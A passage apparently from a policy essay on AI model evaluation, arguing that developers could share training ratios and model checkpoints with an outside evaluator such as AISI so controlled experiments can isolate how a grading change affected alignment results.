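Developers have commercial reasons for secrecy, and a detailed account of some training tasks could help attackers. But developers could publish ratios, which reveal less than absolute numbers, and give the sensitive details only to an outside evaluator. This kind of sharing already happens to some extent. For the Astra tests, AISI had access to the model's full written reasoning and to a version without cyber classifiers, neither of which ordinary users get.

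Disclosure would often change an answer from "no information" to "strong no". OpenAI's statement about its alignment improvements has this effect because it shows that at least two parts of the recipe changed together. An assessor who knew all the other differences too could judge the likely size and direction of the bias, but couldn't separate the effects with only two models.

Access to more versions of the model would help more than documents. If OpenAI kept a checkpoint from just before the new grading was introduced, it could continue training from there twice, once with each kind of grading and everything else the same. AISI could then run its 100 scenarios on both versions. This would take a fraction of the compute of a new pretraining run, and the claim about grading would no longer depend on a comparison between Astra and Sol.
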